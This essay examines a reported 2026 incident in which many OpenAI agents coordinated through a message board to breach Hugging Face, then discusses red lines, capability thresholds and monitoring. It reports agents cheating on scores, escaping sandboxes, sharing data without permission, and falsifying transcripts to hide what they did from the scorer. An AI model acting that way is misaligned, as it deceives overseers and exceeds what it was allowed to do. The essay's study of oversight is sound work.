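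The accounts overlap, and in both the goal was a better test score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but it also describes agents that, because of what they assumed about the scorer, continued the attack days after they had the right flag. METR's explanation fits those agents better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found the flag.

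Both explanations rely on the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. This text is useful evidence of motive but may be incomplete. It is more convincing here because the agents wrote openly about cheating, and their messages and actions matched what they wrote.

### How investigators learn from an incident

METR's investigation shows how an incident study works. Two METR employees and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation had five main stages.

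1. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and how they collaborated. OpenAI chose the dates to cover.
2. They obtained the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and reasoning, although many of them had small gaps.
3. They used AI agents to search and classify the material, because it was far too long to read. This took about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.
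4. They looked for gaps, asked for more data and corrected their account. Only on the third visit did they learn that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name.
5. They published the results after OpenAI had reviewed the text and removed confidential details.

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so some developed a way to make the record show a different action from the one they had taken. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small trials. Its AI classifier had missed some cases, including one involving the agent that started the board. Using a strict search, METR estimated that at least 20% of agents had shown an interest in tampering. Earlier searches with looser criteria gave around 50%.

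OpenAI used the incident for a different kind of search, looking for behaviour it now knew about. Its researchers adjusted an AI monitor to recognise the behaviour and ran the monitor over millions of past runs. They found precursors in training. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at roughly the same rate during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

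A search like this is good at finding more examples of a pattern people have already noticed. It can therefore add a once-unforeseen hazard to a checklist, but the next unforeseen hazard will still be missing from it. METR's questions were broader, but they too came largely from a plan it had published before the investigation began.

### Tests of the parts and of the collective

Before 8 July, OpenAI had evidence about nearly every part of what followed.

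| Part of the incident | Evidence OpenAI already had |
|---|---|
| Skill at breaking into software | ExploitGym and similar tests measured it |
| Cheating on tasks | A familiar problem, and OpenAI had blocked most of the methods it had seen |
| Leaving messages for other agents | A team noticed it in late May |
| Getting past the sandbox | Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over a shared service in June |
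| Hundreds of agents working towards a shared goal | OpenAI's account mentions no earlier test |

The last row is where tests of single agents are weakest. Suppose that one isolated agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A test of 300 agents would have only about a 3% chance of including one, but a launch of 20,000 would have about an 86% chance:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

These numbers are hypothetical, but a rare tendency can become a likely event when a company runs enough agents side by side. Once a board exists, the other agents only need to find it. Their behaviour then depends on what they read there, which testing an agent in isolation does not measure.

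Tests for unforeseen group behaviour were rare elsewhere too. Yu and colleagues found only one among their 210 benchmarks.

### An emergent hazard or a failure of containment

The incident supports the LessWrong objection if the danger came from the group and not from any skill that a test had measured. There is good evidence that it did. The agents pooled discoveries, adopted one another's goals and did things together that they probably could not have done alone. Even specialists did not expect the attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot.

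Others see a more ordinary failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs or failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's experiments support this view. When its researchers repeated the tests with the software and instructions it uses for customers, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The company also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is somewhat weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

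According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company itself blamed alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as much as security. This seems right, because the group's behaviour explains why the danger was greater than that of a single agent, and the weak response explains why it was still there in July after staff had partly seen it in May.

The incident shows that scores for individual agents can understate what many of them will do together. It is not a clean test of the stronger form of the objection, though, because the separate scores did not suggest that the system was safe. The hacking scores were high enough to worry OpenAI, which is why it put the agents in sandboxes.

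It is also a problem for the reader's proposed alternative. A search for software that replicates or sustains itself, eludes control and does harm could have missed this group of agents, because OpenAI had launched them and they did not need to copy themselves. A broader hazard specification, such as "agents act on systems that their operators have not authorised them to use", would have covered the attack without mentioning message boards. It would also have covered the forbidden internet access in May, when there was still time to act. But a specification would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop the tests had compared it with what staff were seeing.

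### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first changes dealt mainly with containment and monitoring. In August it began requiring automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI also began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

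Despite these measures, a model in training used a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a policy statement that OpenAI published on 18 November. The new escape was much less serious, but it used a different gap, so closing the routes that agents had used in July was not enough to prevent it.

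The November statement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes protections from training to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, because it concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models. Its most advanced models no longer have live internet access during training, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. None of these protections requires anyone to predict how a group of agents will behave. Stopping a run works equally well against a hazard that nobody has named, if someone notices it in time.

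Noticing an unlisted hazard is harder to guarantee. OpenAI's monitors also work from a list, though a broad one, of signs such as deception, data theft and sabotage. The company therefore also plans audits to find failures that its existing tests miss. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases a goal it was still working towards.

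OpenAI has also brought in outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models and safeguards, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce's task is closest to that aim, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. In the same month, California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the allegation is accurate, the evaluators will have many more incidents to study.

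In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they have not been given the same access as employees, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo, for example, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

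### What a search that finds nothing can show

If these evaluators find no new danger, the value of that result will depend on how they searched. For a known failure, testers who see no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 trials.

This assumes that the testers would recognise every failure. If they recognise only a share r of them, the limit becomes

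3 / (n × r)

If r is 10%, the same 3,000 trials give a limit of 1%. In an open-ended search, r is unknown because nobody can measure how well a reviewer recognises a kind of failure that no one has seen. METR's two estimates of interest in tampering differed by a factor of about 2.5, even though the investigators knew what they were looking for.

The trials also have to include the situation in which the hazard arises. OpenAI could have tested a million isolated agents without learning how a group would behave.

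The findings from a search give some indication of what remains to be found. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate this, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of findings. Suppose auditors record 200 failures, and ten kinds appear only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 10/200, or 5%. If 80 kinds had appeared only once, it would be 40%, and stopping the search would be hard to justify. But the estimate applies only to further searching by the same method, and even when the chance is 5%, the unseen kinds may include the worst failure.

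Apollo will assess claims about both sides of this problem. One is that thorough red teaming does not lead OpenAI's models to work covertly against the company. Another is that the company could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour if it occurred. The second claim means that r is high, and the first is worth little without it. Testers can estimate r by planting examples of covert behaviour and counting how many the monitors catch, but they can plant only the kinds of behaviour somebody has already imagined.

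## Drawing a concrete red line and judging whether it is crossed

The search is open-ended, and companies keep building and releasing models while evaluators are still looking, so someone has to decide in advance which result would make a company stop. A red line can specify that result if it has six parts. Drink-driving law has all six, and the last column of the table shows what they might be for the runaway AI defined earlier, which survives for 30 days after its operator tries to shut it down.

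| Part | Drink-driving in England | Runaway AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A driver too drunk to control a car | A copy keeps running for 30 days against its operator's orders |
| Measured quantity | Alcohol in the blood | Share of simulated escapes that succeed |
| Cutoff | 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres | 5% of runs |
| Margin | Many drivers can still steer at the limit | The developer acts at 1% |
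| Test schedule | Roadside checks and tests after crashes | Before each large training run and every six months |
| Response | A driving ban | No further training until outside reviewers agree |

The LessWrong reader's three properties describe a hazard but don't specify the other five parts. Without a cutoff, a company can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. It can also carry on after crossing the line if there is no fixed response.

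### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Many company policies take the form of if-then commitments, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that a developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development if they are not ready. People can support the same promise whether they expect the capability next year or never. If the capability never appears, the developer has to do little more than the testing.

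In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls capability X a tripwire and gives five criteria for choosing one. There must be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm. The protections must be difficult to put in place, because a developer can adopt easy ones now. The potential damage must be very high, which he defines as a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance above $10 billion. The description must be clear enough to guide the design of a test, and the capability must be one that could emerge fairly soon. An AI that is good at fraud might fail the third criterion, since banks would respond to the first losses with better detection.

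Of the six tripwires Karnofsky proposes, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. None covers self-replication. He kept the list short by leaving out capabilities for which another tripwire could serve as an early warning, and he mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight only as possible additions. The tripwire closest to describing a runaway AI is therefore an AI that can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost. Karnofsky presents the list as a starting point for debate. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

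His more lasting contribution may be the limit evaluation, the hardest capability test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, his two papers describe a series of increasingly difficult tests.

1. The experiment that would settle the question is to give novices a model and basic equipment and ask them to make and release a weapon. Nobody can run it.
2. The limit evaluation replaces the weapon with something safe. Novices attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, perhaps with a pathogen that does not spread between people, and a control group attempts them without the model.
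3. In a cheaper experiment, a human expert plays the part of the AI and advises novices over a messaging service. This shows which steps need advice, and also whether remote advice makes novices dangerous at all.
4. The cheapest tests are quizzes on chemistry and biology.

In a precedent from the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. It wanted to know how easily another country could do the same.

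If a model fails a task on the ladder that is a prerequisite for the limit evaluation, it should fail the limit evaluation too. An inexpensive test can therefore support an argument that the model lacks a specific capability. A model that passes the limit evaluation, at the top of the ladder, may still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky therefore argues that the developer should assume the model probably has the capability and act accordingly.

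Even a limit evaluation needs a cutoff. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 12% of the time. If the results were 10 of 100 and 30 of 100, that probability would fall below one in a thousand. The larger trial takes longer and costs more, and the developer may have a better model before it ends.

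The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of superhuman AI, published *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* in 2024. MIRI accepts that evaluations can set a lower limit on what a model can do, and can assess some risks of misuse if the evaluators try hard enough. But it argues that they cannot set an upper limit or reliably assess the risks from autonomous systems. In the weapons and hacking tests on Karnofsky's list, people try to get as much as they can out of the model, as real attackers would. An autonomous system, however, might have its own reasons for doing badly on a test, and making the test harder would not remove those reasons.

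### A template for developers behind the frontier

Few developers can afford a laboratory trial for every model, and those with weak models have little reason to run one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that other companies can adapt, lets such developers start with cheap benchmarks. A developer may treat its model as safe from catastrophic risks while three conditions hold:

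- The model scores below a set limit on every one of several general tests, such as school and university questions, mathematics and programming.
- It also scores below a set limit on every test related to a hazard, such as correcting laboratory instructions or finding flaws in software.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer has to begin more thorough testing, so a low score on one test cannot make up for a high score on another.

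The general limit covers dangers missing from the hazard list. A model that is weak at everything is unlikely to be dangerous in an unforeseen way, so the developer doesn't need to know which skill to worry about. The hazard tests cover models with one unusual strength.

In the next stage, the developer tests the first model that exceeds a limit, then any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one tested. It also repeats the tests at least every six months, because better prompts and tools can make an old model more capable. For each hazard, the testers look for a task that any dangerous model could do but this model cannot, even with serious effort. If they cannot find one, the developer must install the protections for that hazard or halt frontier development and deployment until it can. It must also halt further development if it cannot confirm within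 four weeks that its security is adequate.

METR provides most of the parts of a red line but leaves the cutoffs blank, supplying reference scores instead. On the laboratory instructions test, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4% and human experts scored 79%. METR advises developers to set their limits well below such scores. Because the reference scores date from 2024, a developer's model could exceed them and still be far behind the best models of 2026. A fixed standard should work this way if the danger does not shrink as other models improve.

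The template lists three hazards: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. It also has a space for others, where self-replication would have to be added.

### How early the alarm has to sound

A developer that waits until a model reaches the line has no time left to respond. If the measured quantity doubles at a steady rate, the right level for the alarm is

alarm = line / 2^(T/D)

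where T is the time needed for testing and response and D is the doubling time. Suppose the line is a time horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every four months, and testing and response take six months. Horizons then grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before the response is ready, so the alarm has to sound at about 14 hours.

The 40-hour figure is only an illustration. It came up in four of the 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), but as a milestone on the way to automated research, not as a limit. The alarm level also depends heavily on the other two numbers.

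| Doubling time | Testing and response | Alarm for a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 22 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 14 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 5 hours |

The last row applies to a developer that needs six months to respond and tests only every six months, so a model that passes the alarm level the day after a test could go undetected until the next one. Errors in the human times could also make the true horizon 2.3 times the measured one, and allowing for this would lower the alarm level further, from 5 hours to about 2 hours 10 minutes. GPT-5, with a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would have set off that alarm in August 2025, although METR had judged that further incremental development of such models was unlikely to be dangerous. A developer that allows for every delay and error at once will get alarms for models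 that nobody considers dangerous, and will be tempted to ignore them.

Besides providing time, a margin can put the alarm within the range that existing tests can measure. In the spring of 2026, METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so nobody could have tested a model directly against a 40-hour red line, but an alarm at 14 hours was just within range.

METR made this kind of calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It resampled its data many times and used each sample to estimate the model's time horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models. It then projected each sample forward, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The worst case, which only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other ways of making the projection would stay below 20 hours, a horizon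 it considered too short for catastrophe through automated research or rogue replication.

The first figure is a measurement extended by a trend, while the second is a reasoned judgement. METR defined the research danger as a tenfold acceleration. At least in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes people more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it, which rules out a tenfold gain there as long as they have to review it. For rogue replication, METR argued that an agent hiding from the police must be much more reliable than one that fails half its 20-hour tasks. It had also seen agents solve hour-long programming problems but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Part of the case rested on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify, such as that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities.

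By May 2026, METR had listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This does not refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models, and METR had warned that a break in the trend could make it wrong. But Anthropic's model had passed the projection's worst case within weeks of the date, and it may have passed 20 hours as well.

### What company thresholds measure

The companies' own thresholds are mostly qualitative. Some describe a model's skill, some the help it gives an attacker, and some its effect on the pace of AI research.

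| Threshold | What a model would have to do | Words that need a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity (2026) | Find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step human guidance | "Many" systems, "well-protected" |
| Google DeepMind, biology (2024) | Help a non-expert develop a known biological threat | "Significantly" |
| Anthropic, AI research (2026) | Compress two years of AI progress into one | Which progress, and how much of it is due to AI |

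A skill is the easiest of the three to test, because the tester needs only the model and a task. Testing whether a model helps an attacker also requires people, and a comparison with what they could do using search engines and textbooks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) singles out "meaningful uplift" as a phrase that points to the right danger but is too loose to enforce consistently.

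The threshold for AI research comes closest to measuring what happens in the world, but it is also the hardest to define. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February (Anthropic, 2026), described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 defined the threshold more clearly. The same company could cross the threshold under one reading but not the other. If progress rises with the square root of research labour and the square root of computing power, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about 41%.

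METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic found that the company's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which appears to be just below the policy's red line. However, the policy compares progress with the years from 2018 to 2024, so the true multiple is above 1.9 if progress was already faster than that by 2025. The policy also counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. If AI accounts for two-thirds of it, for example, the multiple falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Two careful people could therefore use the same measurements and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its line.

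Anthropic's autonomy thresholds have also moved from skills to effects. Its first policy counted early signs of autonomous self-replication as a warning and listed placeholder tasks to test for them. Anthropic later replaced those tasks with ones it considered a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first, so Anthropic rewrote it to remove the ambiguity. The relevant thresholds no longer include self-replication, so an AI that could keep itself running on stolen servers but contributed little to research would not cross a threshold specific to that ability.

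The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less definite. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Anthropic's 2024 policy included a commitment to pause deployment and development when necessary. In Anthropic's 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the thresholds appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, beside an overview of the protections Anthropic plans, and such plans are easier to revise than a commitment to pause.

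### When a model reaches the line

Tests are most conclusive when a model is far from a threshold. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's autonomy tests, and the company had to rely on other evidence. A saturated test rules out the most reassuring explanation, that the model is too weak to do the tested tasks. But it cannot distinguish a model just above the test's ceiling from one far above it, and the threshold may lie between the two.

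OpenAI faced the same kind of decision about hacking. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described the evidence as preliminary and announced stronger monitoring and security. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the first model to meet the threshold.

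A margin is meant to allow action on preliminary evidence, and in this respect the process worked, although OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face intrusion. The final decision still needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, on every run it finished. Zero Energy comes close to a limit evaluation for hacking, but it is one network rather than "many well-protected systems", so someone has to decide how far the result generalises.

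Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was at the same time revising the framework that contains the Critical threshold, and that the new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. It is reasonable to revise a policy after an incident it failed to prevent. But when a company rewrites its limits while a model is approaching one of them, outsiders cannot tell whether it is improving the policy or relaxing it to accommodate the model.

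OpenAI's response to a "critical" rating changed between 2024 and 2026. Under its 2024 framework, the company could continue developing a model only if the model's risk after protections was "high" or lower. In 2026, a "critical" rating led to stronger safeguards but did not by itself stop the release. The two rules may be more similar than they look, because good enough protections would also have lowered the score under the old one.

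OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. At each stage, people within the organisation decide whether the evidence from tests is enough.

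### Red lines that apply to everyone

The main argument for shared red lines is that a company that stops alone may fall behind one that doesn't. One of the best-known shared lines came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks between scientists from China and the West. Field and colleagues quote it as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval."

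This rule covers the first of the LessWrong reader's three properties and is short enough for anyone to understand, but applying it is harder. Palisade's agents copied themselves across several countries because researchers had told them to, so they had human approval. A criminal could give the same approval. An AI that did nearly all the work on its own successor would also stay within the rule if its developer's staff approved each step. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that even a compiler, which makes other programs run faster, blurs the definition of self-improvement.

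The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the campaign as gaining support around the world for "clear and verifiable" thresholds. Demanding clear thresholds does not set one, so the LessWrong reader's question, "where is the AI redline?", also applies to the campaign.

Some laws set more exact thresholds, but for the harm an AI system could cause rather than for the system itself. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It requires the largest developers to assess such risks and publish their plans for managing them. A regulator can measure the deaths and damage after a disaster, but someone still has to work out beforehand which models could cause one.

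In early December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a system with the right aims could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They did not specify who would enforce these rules. OpenAI had paused its training without knowing whether its competitors were applying similar standards, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for common standards.

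The quantity they favour, together with other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage of n tokens carries b bits of surprise for the model in total, then

perplexity = 2^(b/n)

A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. Measuring perplexity doesn't require a list of dangerous skills, and the measure has no ceiling like those that made so many tests useless.

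Perplexity has serious faults as a shared limit, some of which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. Laboratories cannot easily compare their values, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models each assign a passage a total surprisal of 400 bits, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their perplexities are 16 and about 9.2. The second model looks far more capable although its predictions are no better. Perplexity also does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without its perplexity changing. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the values it has published, because they come from its internal code.

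For the first limit, Altman and Brockman suggest criteria based on how well people can monitor a model. These criteria are closer to the danger the two describe, since OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. But they are also much harder to reduce to one number.

### Vague lines and precise ones

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, even though 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the actual danger. For example, anyone with the right access can calculate a model's perplexity to several decimal places, but a model on the safe side of a perplexity limit may still be dangerous.

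A red line written in words describes the hazard itself, so it covers routes to harm that nobody has thought of, as the general definition in the chemical weapons treaty covered Novichok. Developers also cannot train a model to pass it, as they can with a benchmark. It is also less likely to become outdated than a fixed threshold. One interviewee expected that any such threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because a model might cross it without much happening.

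The argument for precision is that a company with a finished model and impatient investors will tend to read a word like "significantly" in its own favour. One interviewee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A number leaves less room for interpretation when the company has the most reason to want it, and outsiders can see when somebody changes the number.

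Jackson and colleagues discuss a third option, setting a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose society will accept at most a 5% chance a year that a certain kind of attack succeeds, 20 groups attempt it each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 2%. If an AI model raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 9.5%, which is over the limit. With only five groups, the same model would bring it to about 2.5%, which is within the limit. This kind of limit is precise and tied to the harm, but whether a model crosses it depends on the number of attackers, which no test of the model can measure. Experts would have to estimate most of the inputs, and the developer could dispute every estimate.

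Several of the interviewees preferred transparency to fixed limits, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use. If they do, a red line that applies only at public release would come too late. Reporting would at least let outsiders know about such models, but it would not oblige anyone to stop. These views come from a small, non-random sample of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, and the interviews predate the incidents and threshold decisions of 2026.

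A red line for AI could get precision and breadth from separate rules, as English drink-driving law does. That law makes it an offence to drive above the alcohol limit, and a separate offence to drive while unfit through drink, whatever the reading. For AI, the line would be a description of the hazard, and a number would serve as an alarm that triggers a fixed response without further argument. A system that met the description would cross the line however low its number. In July 2026, for instance, agents acting on another company's servers without permission would have been enough to stop the tests, whatever the agents' time horizon.

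This arrangement limits the developer's discretion only when the number is high, because the developer then has to act. If the number is low, people still have to decide whether something they have seen meets the description, and they may work for the company that would have to stop. METR's template requires a named committee to approve any change to the policy two weeks in advance, a third party to review the test results, and an outside organisation to audit compliance every year. These provisions concern who enforces the red line, which matters more as its wording becomes broader.
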